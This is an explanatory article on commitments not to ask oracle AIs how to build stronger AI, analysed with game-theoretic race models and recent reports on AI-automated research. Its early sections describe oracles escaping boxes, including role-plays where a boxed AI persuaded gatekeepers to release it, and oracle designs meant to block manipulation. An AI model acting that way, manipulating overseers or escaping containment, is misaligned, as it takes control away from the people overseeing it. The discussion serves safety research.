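# Commitments not to ask an oracle AI how to build stronger AI, and whether they survive a race

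## Oracles, capability questions and the race to ask them

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. Philosophers took up the design as a cautious way to benefit from a machine far more intelligent than its makers, because people would get its knowledge and decide for themselves how to act on it. Asking the oracle how to build a stronger AI undoes much of that caution. An owner can decide not to ask, but that decision may not last when a rival also owns an oracle. Most of the tools for studying such promises under competition come from game theory.

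### What an oracle is, and why its answers matter

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed oracle AI at length in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Their oracle is confined to a "box" and can affect the world only through the channel that carries questions and answers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with two bolder designs: the genie, which carries out a command, then waits for the next one, and the sovereign, which pursues broad goals without waiting for orders.

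Much of this literature is about the risk that an oracle with its own aims will use its answers to get out of the box. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, describes role-plays in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, played the boxed machine and persuaded three of five human gatekeepers to release him. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, offer two designs against that risk. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only in the rare cases where a mechanism hides its answer from everybody and an automatic judge later scores the answer against what happened. In all other cases the machine shuts down before anyone reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of permitted answers that is too short to hold a manipulative message.

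Even if both designs work perfectly, and the owner has a truthful machine that cannot escape, its true answers still change what people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast earns 7.8 once the public has read a forecast of 6.

A true answer about AI research can matter far more than that, and neither design prevents the oracle from giving one. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest, among other uses, having the low-bandwidth oracle choose the most promising project from a list, machine learning projects included. Five bits, the safe limit in one of their examples, are enough to pick the best of 32 training methods, and ten bits are enough for 1,024. The counterfactual oracle needs questions that can be scored automatically, and the test results of a new training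 method are easy to score this way.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues for oracles on the grounds that groups with opposed values would never agree on what goals a safe autonomous AI should have, but could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. That makes the oracle an easier engineering target. It also means that a safe oracle will answer whoever controls it, on any subject they raise.

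### Capability questions

A capability question is one whose answer would help someone build a more capable AI system, such as "Which change to our training algorithm would give the same performance with half the computing power?" The answer to "Will this bridge survive a once-in-a-century flood?" would not help with that.

Questions that serve both safety and capabilities are the difficult cases. Safety researchers want better interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, so that they can catch a model that deceives its users. But if they ask an oracle for a better interpretability method, the answer may also let engineers see which parts of the training data teach the model nothing, and so speed up training. Such a question still counts as a capability question, even if the person asking has good intentions, because the definition depends on what an answer would help people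 do.

Restraint means having an oracle and not asking it capability questions. The closest real case so far is a plan by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Safety work is exempt, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company alone decides which work counts as safety. This objection applies directly to work that improves both safety and capabilities.

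### How much AI research AI already does

Nobody has built a pure oracle as powerful as the ones these authors imagined. The nearest counterpart is a laboratory that uses its best model for its own AI research. Several figures from the autumn of 2026 are imperfect measures of how far this practice has gone.

Anthropic announced in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and models carried out the work, and a separate Claude model graded each kind on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no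 human involvement). "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people supervise. No work reached AL5, while more than 90% involved at least collaboration with AI. Anthropic was therefore assessing its own work with its own model. The share of tasks Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research is going, because a laboratory could hand over a quarter of its work and go no faster if the delays were elsewhere.

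METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed directly. It spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central finding that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is also about double, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its plausible range as 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth in the earlier years may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rise look steep.

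METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. It ruled out faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train models). A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. The public can check only part of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The doubling in test scores looks fairly solid, but the 80% figure is a judgement by well-placed people.

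Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability progress. On 9 November, the technical documentation for its newest released model put that model below the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the first assessment covers one model and the second covers the company's overall course. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models of mid-July may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. A commitment to stop asking an oracle how to build stronger AI once AI doubles research speed is likely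 to lead to similar disputes over when that happened.

OpenAI, a rival laboratory, announced in September 2026 that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction. The Indian Express reports that the company also claims strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028.

Despite this activity, people still ask the questions. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarizes METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A researcher who gives a model problems and works with its answers is in a fairly similar position to someone questioning an oracle.

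### How asking differs from building

Most proposals for controlling AI development concern the training runs, chips and data centres used to build AI. Asking an oracle how to build stronger AI is a different kind of act, and commitments designed for building AI may not work for it.

Asking an oracle how to build stronger AI leaves little physical trace compared with a frontier training run, which occupies a great deal of hardware for a long time. The question is a few lines of text, and the hardware that answers it looks the same from outside whether the subject is training algorithms or tides. METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled without any matching acceleration in training compute, so an observer who tracked only the size of its training runs would have missed the change. Even inside a lab, a question would be one item among many. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed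 more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August alone. Using an answer is easier to notice than getting it, because somebody has to run experiments and eventually train a model.

Laboratories can also copy each other's answers. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and McCandlish wrote that the details risked handing others a roadmap. He acknowledged that the company also had commercial reasons for secrecy. If a written account of what drives the acceleration could speed up a rival, the answers behind it could help that rival even more. One laboratory's restraint therefore achieves less than it seems to if another laboratory asks and its answers leak.

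An owner can switch off a data centre or delete a model, but researchers who have read about a better training method will still know it. Penalties can deter people from asking, but they cannot restore the earlier position, as dismantling a machine sometimes can. A commitment about questions therefore has to work mainly by stopping people before they get an answer.

### The games behind a race

In a race, each actor gains by being ahead of the others in AI capability. For example, two laboratories might each have an oracle and must choose whether to ask it capability questions.

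A dominant strategy is a choice that serves an actor better than any alternative, whatever the others do. If a laboratory does better by asking than by refraining, whether or not its rival asks, then asking is dominant.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. It may still be bad for everyone involved.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory does better by asking the oracle how to build stronger AI, whatever the other does. So both ask, and both end up worse off than if neither had, because both now face the danger of AI built in haste.

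The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. A laboratory in this game prefers not to ask the oracle as long as its rival doesn't, and asks only because it fears that the rival will. Mutual restraint and mutual asking are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each laboratory expects the other to do.

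Anyone designing a commitment not to ask needs to know whether the laboratories are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, good evidence that its rival is refraining is enough to make a laboratory refrain too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory does better by asking even if its rival refrains, so the commitment has to change the payoffs.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that an actor can gain by giving up some of its own freedom. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy believes it will fight. A commitment, in this sense, is a promise backed by something that makes breaking it impossible, harmful to whoever made it, or visible, so that others can rely on it in a way they can't rely on a press release alone.

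It is debatable which game the real laboratories are playing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that competition drives a race to the bottom. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also maintains that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and that rivals then copy them. If he is right, restraint brings some benefit to the laboratory that practices it, and the game is somewhat closer to a stag hunt. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, which works against restraint.

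### Reading "development speed" as asking

Formal models of AI races contain little about questions put to an oracle. Their actors choose how fast to develop AI, or how much speed to give up for safety. The models can be applied to oracles by treating development speed as the rate at which an actor asks capability questions and uses the answers. A laboratory that refrains from asking is then a slow developer, and one that asks in secret is a fast developer that claims to be slow.

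The translation is usable but imperfect, partly because answers do not turn into progress at a fixed rate. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees, in informal polls, rated themselves around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, while the company as a whole sped up about twofold. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and rightly, since people answered them with little effort. Still, one would expect a gap of that size if experiments, computing time and human judgement set much of the pace. The gap may shrink, since METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

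A laboratory that stops asking an oracle how to build stronger AI keeps the answers it has and may go on making progress from them for months. Models in which an actor can slow down at will therefore overstate how quickly restraint takes effect. Progress through answers may also come in jumps, and a single good or stolen answer could wipe out a lead that would last in a model where progress is smooth.

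Many race models also fit the oracle case poorly because they treat safety as something an actor gains by going slower, which overstates what a laboratory gives up through restraint. A laboratory that refuses to ask its oracle about capabilities can still ask it as many safety questions as it likes. However, each question it allows that bears on both safety and capabilities weakens its restraint.

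The commitment is weakest where it relies on a person doing the asking. A pure oracle answers only the questions a person chooses to put to it. When Claude leads a research task, however, a person gives a general instruction, and the model works out the smaller problems and solves them as it goes. Some of those problems would count as capability questions if a person typed them, but because nobody does, a rule that governs only what people ask doesn't cover them.

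## Working out whether asking pays: the single choice

Suppose two laboratories each own an oracle and must choose, once and simultaneously, whether to ask it capability questions. Asking improves a laboratory's chance of winning the race but also raises the chance of a disaster that would ruin both. The sizes of these two effects determine whether the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or no dilemma.

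### Three cases

The numbers below are an illustration made for this text and do not estimate any real risk. A laboratory gets 0 if a disaster happens, 1 if it survives but loses the race, and 2 if it survives and wins. Its expected payoff is

payoff = (1 − probability of disaster) × (1 + probability of winning)

If both laboratories ask or both refrain, each wins with probability 0.5. If only one asks, it wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. The cases differ only in how likely a disaster is when neither laboratory asks, when one does and when both do.

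| Disaster risk with 0, 1 and 2 askers | Both refrain | Lone asker | Lone refrainer | Both ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 1.05 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.35 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.90 | Stag hunt |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.75 | Refraining is dominant |

In the top row, a laboratory whose rival refrains gets 1.44 by asking and 1.35 by refraining. If the rival asks, the laboratory gets 1.05 by asking and 0.96 by refraining. Asking is better by 0.09 either way, so both ask, and each gets 1.05 instead of the 1.35 it would have got if both had refrained.

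In the middle row, asking is more dangerous. A lone asker now gets only 1.26, so a laboratory that trusts its rival to refrain will refrain too. One that expects its rival to ask still does slightly better by asking (0.90 versus 0.84). In the bottom row, a second asker adds so much danger that refraining is better even if the rival asks, so a laboratory doesn't need a promise from its rival.

If the rival refrains, asking raises the second factor in the formula from 1.5 to 1.8, so it is worth doing unless it cuts the chance of survival by more than a sixth. If the rival asks, asking raises that factor from 1.2 to 1.5, and the threshold is a fifth. Anyone judging a real case has to make both comparisons, with better numbers if they can get them. The result depends heavily on the danger. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026),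 two reckless players do better than two careful ones until one counts the accumulated risk.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, make much the same comparison for two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop. Each firm weighs the proportional rise in its profits against the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At low risk a firm goes on whatever its rival does. At high risk it wants to stop if, and only if, its rival stops too. (Their firms can also watch and answer each other over time, which a single choice leaves out.)

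It is hard to tell from public statements which case the real laboratories are in. Fudenberg and Koh open with an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would advocate a pause, provided he knew every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer that. Both answers fit either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, since in both games everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race. It would be more informative to ask whether either man would still pause if his rivals had already stopped and he could continue undetected. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. That slightly suggests a prisoner's dilemma, since in a stag hunt good evidence about what the rival will do could be enough without enforcement.

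In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) analyse two states in a similar way. Each can pause or race towards an AI far beyond human abilities, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state can still win, but less often, so it reasonably represents a laboratory that doesn't ask its oracle how to build stronger AI but keeps its human researchers at work.

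They measure the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, racing is the only stable outcome under their formulas if that harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. The stag hunt therefore covers a wide range, although they base the assumed 15% rather loosely on surveys of researchers. When one state is ahead, there can also be a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

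Laboratories act on their own estimates of the risk, which may differ. Suppose one believes the risk in the top row of the table and its rival believes the risk in the middle row. The first asks whatever its rival does, and the second asks because it expects the first to, so the more optimistic laboratory's estimate leads both to ask. Only a rival that believed the risk in the bottom row would refuse to ask, and it would expect to lose the race four times in five.

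### How much restraint a lead allows

The example assumes that the laboratories are equals and that each either asks or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) drops both assumptions. Most later models of AI races start from this paper.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as it should; if it doesn't, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if another team's AI succeeds. Enmity runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad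 as a disaster. The three cases above correspond to an enmity of 0.5, because a surviving loser gets half as much as a surviving winner.

We can apply this to oracles by treating safety as restraint. A team with a safety level of 1 never asks a capability question, and a team with a safety level of 0 asks every one it can think of.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be and still win. If it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below a safety of s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ. If the second team lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e), where e is its enmity. Overtaking pays when

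s − Δ > s(1 − e), that is, when s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore have a safety level of at most Δ/e, or be completely safe if Δ/e is above 1. This is the formula in the paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The second team would get 0.2 by overtaking (0.4 − 0.2) and 0.2 by standing aside (0.4 × 0.5), so it gains nothing from overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team could win with a safety of just under 0.3, which it would prefer to the 0.25 it would get by standing aside (0.5 × 0.5).

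Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, obtain the same safety level of 0.4 for the leader as a limiting case of a more general model, which also gives the second team's safety as 0.2. With that safety, the second team catches up with the leader exactly, so the leader would fall behind if it were any safer. The leader therefore causes a disaster 60% of the time, even though it knows it is ahead. To be completely safe, it would need a lead as large as the enmity, here 0.5.

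The oracle case differs most from the model in that the model holds capability fixed, whereas an answer to a capability question permanently raises a laboratory's capability. If the follower in the example gets an answer worth 0.1, the leader's lead halves, and the safety it can maintain drops from 0.4 to 0.2. An answer worth 0.2 reduces that safety to zero. A leader that wants to rely on its lead has to allow for answers it can't see the follower getting.

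Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is doubtful for oracles, because a losing laboratory may also run dangerous experiments based on its oracle's answers. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the chance of disaster too, the risk rises. Each team then has less reason to be careful, since its own care has less effect on the outcome.

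### More teams and more information

Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 50% for two teams and 80% for five if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk rises from 67% to 83% if every team knows every capability, and from 78% to 86% if each team knows only its own. The one exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

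Total ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, but whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on the circumstances. In the example just given, public knowledge is safer. But with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 3, two teams run no risk in ignorance, a 15% risk if each knows only its own capability, and a 30% risk if each also knows the other's. Public knowledge is more dangerous in this case because closely matched teams take large risks however strong they are, whereas under private knowledge only teams that know they are weak do so, and the winner is seldom weak.

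In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in score makes victory much more likely, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when their measure of decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because a leader that sees a close rival can be slightly more careful without being certain to lose.

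In one of their historical cases, secrecy led the United States to take risks because it wrongly thought it was behind. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles in a hurry, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. A single case can't confirm the model, though.

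Asking an oracle for better training methods is probably not very decisive yet. Anthropic as a whole sped up far less than its staff's ratings of their own productivity suggest, so a laboratory that asks more can't count on gaining a proportionate lead. If so, laboratories have fairly little to fear from showing each other how capable they are. A better oracle would give more reliable answers and make the race more decisive, and the same openness could then do harm.

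Both papers are about knowing a rival's capability, not about knowing whether the rival is asking capability questions. An inspector could report whether a rival is asking them without disclosing how capable it is.

### Why a self-interested laboratory might refrain

The most obvious reason is that both sides would suffer the disaster. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list several routes to catastrophe, including misaligned AI taking control, deliberate misuse and preventive war, and argue that racing makes them more likely for the eventual winner too. This is a good reason, but the top row of the table shows that it may not be enough, because a laboratory counts its own ruin but not its rival's.

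Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning is worth as much as people think, so they lower the payoff of racing alone until it equals the payoff of joint restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but in their revised figures it still does as well as refraining if the rival refrains, and better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends heavily on the further claim that racing provokes rivals who might otherwise hold back.

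The risk of leaks can remove the incentive to ask. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that laboratories can't currently stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its outputs. An answer that fits on a few pages is even easier to steal. Suppose that leaks cut the lone asker's chance of winning in the top row from 0.8 to 0.65. It then gets 1.32, less than the 1.35 from joint restraint. The laboratory that refrained gets 1.08, more than the 1.05 it would get by asking as well. Refraining is now the better choice whatever the other laboratory does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. But leaks only deter a laboratory that expects them, and it may respond by tightening security rather than asking less. A leaked answer can also add to the danger, since two laboratories can then act on it.

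Doubt about the oracle's answer is another reason a laboratory might refrain from asking, but a weak one. If the oracle is right half the time and a wrong answer does neither good nor harm, the lone asker in the top row gets 1.44 half the time and 1.35 the other half. The average, 1.395, is still better than refraining. Doubt is a good reason to refrain only if checking the answer takes substantial resources or a wrong answer is dangerous.

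The expense of checking an oracle's answers may not deter a laboratory in a race from asking, because the laboratory can skip the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI makes work cheap to produce, while human time limits how much of it anyone can check. Competing firms then profit from using unchecked work, because they keep the gains and spread the risk over everyone else. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the oracle case well, because a laboratory that doubts an answer and fears its rival has some reason to try the answer anyway.

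The last reason to refrain is a safe lead, though this gives no reason to the laboratory that is behind. A laboratory far enough ahead can win without asking, as the formula for the leader's safety shows. Its followers may also be less of a threat. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A lead may be worth much less among bitter rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model, by Stafford and others, in which a wider gap makes the race riskier when enmity is high.

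### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when competing companies would all spend enough on safety. A company cooperates, they assume, if it expects more from cooperating than from defecting, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. In the stag hunt of the middle row, with p as the probability that the rival refrains, refraining pays when

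1.35p + 0.84(1 − p) > 1.26p + 0.90(1 − p), that is, when p > 0.4

A laboratory should refrain once it is somewhat more than 40% sure that its rival will too. In the prisoner's dilemma, asking is better by 0.09 whatever p is, so trusting the rival is never enough reason to refrain.

Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation:

- The companies trust each other to cooperate.
- They gain a lot if both cooperate.
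- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that defects alone gains little.
- Both lose a lot if both defect.

Small changes in these conditions can matter a lot. If a guaranteed share of the winner's profits, for example, raised the lone refrainer's payoff in the stag hunt from 0.84 to 0.88, the trust a laboratory needs in order to refrain would fall from 40% to 18%. Protecting a laboratory from the losses of refraining alone may be easier than convincing it that its rival is honest.

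They also observe that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. A designer who doesn't know which game the laboratories are in should therefore plan for the prisoner's dilemma.

Trust can even backfire when each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Askell and colleagues mention such games, and the worked example becomes one if the disaster risks are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. A laboratory still does better by asking if its rival refrains (1.44 against 1.35), but it does worse by asking if its rival already asks (0.90 against 0.96). Each laboratory would like to be the only one asking, so a believable promise to refrain gives the other a reason to ask.

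Askell and colleagues' analysis is somewhat hard to apply to oracles. In their analysis, companies that cooperate still compete in research but don't cut safety to get ahead. Asking capability questions is a form of research, so a laboratory that stops asking them gives up more than those companies do. Askell and colleagues also count on customers to pay less for unsafe products, but customers can't tell from a product whether its makers got the training method from an oracle. They also acknowledge that a company may defect without meaning to, which could happen often with an oracle because some safety questions are also capability questions.

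### Can a restrained oracle compete?

An older objection to oracles in general is that even if someone built a safe one, others would still want to build agents, AI systems that act on their own, because agents can do more and do it faster. The essayist Gwern made this argument in 2016. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered it in a LessWrong forum post with five reasons for thinking that oracles could compete. He said at the time that his confidence was low, and in 2022 he added that the post had errors and no longer reflected his thinking. The reasons are still worth testing, because a laboratory that refrains from asking needs some answer to the objection.

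His first reason is that people can ask a weak oracle how to build a stronger one, which is a very clear example of a capability question. This may well make the oracle competitive, but only for an owner who asks. An owner who has promised not to ask keeps the same oracle while its rivals improve theirs, so the objection applies to that owner more strongly than before.

The same reason weakens two of the others. Byrnes wants a technical barrier between the systems people use and the most dangerous ones, and he expects an oracle to be harder to convert into an uncontrolled agent than a restricted agent would be. But he also suggests asking the oracle how to design a safe agent. An oracle that can answer that can presumably help design an unsafe one, so much of the barrier depends on nobody asking. He also wants a rule simple enough for outside auditors to check, that advanced AI may do nothing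 except "output pixels onto a screen". Instructions for building stronger AI can be output that way too, so an auditor could certify full compliance at a laboratory that asked nothing but capability questions.

One commenter on the post doubts that such lines would hold for long, because an organisation that improves its AI in small steps will argue each time that the next step is still allowed, especially if stopping would help a competitor.

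Another of Byrnes's reasons does better. He argues that someone will always be able to build a stronger and less safe design, so people will have to agree to stop somewhere. They might as well stop at oracles, which could already give them new technology and help them think more clearly. (His remaining reason, that a solution need only last until people's ideas about AI are out of date, is one he says he hates.)

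The worked example can include the value of an oracle's other answers. Suppose that using the oracle for work such as medicine and engineering is worth an extra amount v to every laboratory that survives, whether or not it also asks capability questions. In the top row, joint restraint is now worth 0.9 × (1.5 + v), and asking alone is worth 0.8 × (1.8 + v). When v is above 0.9, refraining is better whether the rival refrains or asks. An owner with a very useful oracle has more to lose in a disaster, and this can outweigh the advantage of winning. But the calculation assumes that both laboratories get the same v. If asking capability questions gives a laboratory an oracle that is also much better at medicine and engineering, the laboratory is again tempted to ask.

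## Working out whether restraint can last: repeated choices

Laboratories that own an oracle can choose repeatedly whether to ask it how to build stronger AI. They can ask, stop, and start again, and each can respond to what the other has just done. The prospect of a response can make a laboratory refrain from asking even in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would ask if it could choose only once.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, each laboratory gets 1.35 if both refrain and 1.05 if both ask, while a laboratory that asks alone gets 1.44. Suppose, for illustration, that these are the profits from one round and that the laboratories play repeatedly. Each refrains until one of them asks, then asks in every later round. A laboratory that asks first gains 0.09 once and then loses 0.30 in every later round. Asking first is profitable only if the laboratory values a profit in the next round at less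 than 23% of the same profit now. If its rival takes two rounds to notice, the laboratory gains 0.09 twice before the losses begin, and the threshold rises to 48%.

The threat also works only if there is a next round. If both laboratories know which round is the last, neither can be punished later for asking in it, so both ask. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last one, so they ask there too, and the same reasoning rules out restraint in every earlier round. Repetition therefore helps much less in a race that ends on a known date, or that a single answer can settle.

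### Stopping where a rival can see it

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that advance a dangerous technology until they stop for good. If each of two firms sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which it would stop if its rival stood still. The argument starts with the last firm to stop. Once its rival has stopped, it wants to stop at that point too, so a firm that stops first knows that the other will see this and follow. The argument also works for more than two firms, because the firms still going see each stop, until the last one stops as well.

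Competition still takes the technology further than a monopolist would. In one of their examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of progress. Under their formulas, the monopolist stops at about 1.9 units, and the limit for two competitors is about 3.5, where the hazard is nearly twice as high.

This reasoning fails if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, even though it is certain to end in disaster.

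### A race against a safety threshold

A laboratory that has stopped asking capability questions can start again at any time, so a model in which stopping is permanent fits it poorly. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can change speed whenever they like.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the leading firm. Progress in safety research and institutions raises a safety threshold at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard stays the same or grows as the frontier moves further ahead. A pause then doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the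 frontier remains above the threshold until the threshold catches up.

Each unit of a firm's speed adds α to the growth rate of its profits, and each unit of its rival's speed subtracts β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow at rate α − β if both race. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose speed again stands for asking capability questions and using the answers. A paced laboratory may still ask some, because pacing in this model means advancing at speed g rather than stopping. But if its human researchers already advance at g without the oracle, it can't ask any without exceeding that speed.

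Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance along it together. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader does whatever is best for itself, which often means waiting. Their main theorem covers equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the firms' current positions and the threshold.

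### Effective hazard and the three regions

The hazard may grow as a race goes on, so it helps to summarise it in one number. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make an endless race, starting at the safety threshold, worth exactly as much as the actual race with its changing hazard. In symbols,

λ_eff = 1/R − (r − α + β)

where R is the expected value of both firms racing forever from the threshold, per unit of current profit. Without any danger, profits in the race would grow at α − β while the firm discounted them at r, so the race would be worth 1/(r − α + β). A constant hazard λ works like extra discounting and reduces this to 1/(r − α + β + λ). Setting that equal to R and solving for λ gives the formula. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the effective hazard is simply that hazard.

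The theorem divides all cases into three regions:

- **λ_eff below (1 − g)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of this kind has level firms pacing along the threshold forever.
- **λ_eff between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **λ_eff above (1 − g)α:** pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. Racing makes each firm faster by 1 − g, so profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the effective hazard is smaller than this increase in growth, both firms prefer joint racing to joint pacing, and either can guarantee itself the value of joint racing by racing, whatever its rival does.

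The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races regardless. If the leader slows from 1 to g, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and gets nothing from the rival in return, so it slows only if the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α. The middle region is therefore (1 − g)β wide, and it exists only because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table also uses a discount rate of 3, as Fudenberg and Koh do in their examples, and gives values per unit of current profit. "Pacing alone" is the value to a leader so far ahead that its racing rival never catches up.

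| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Pacing alone | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

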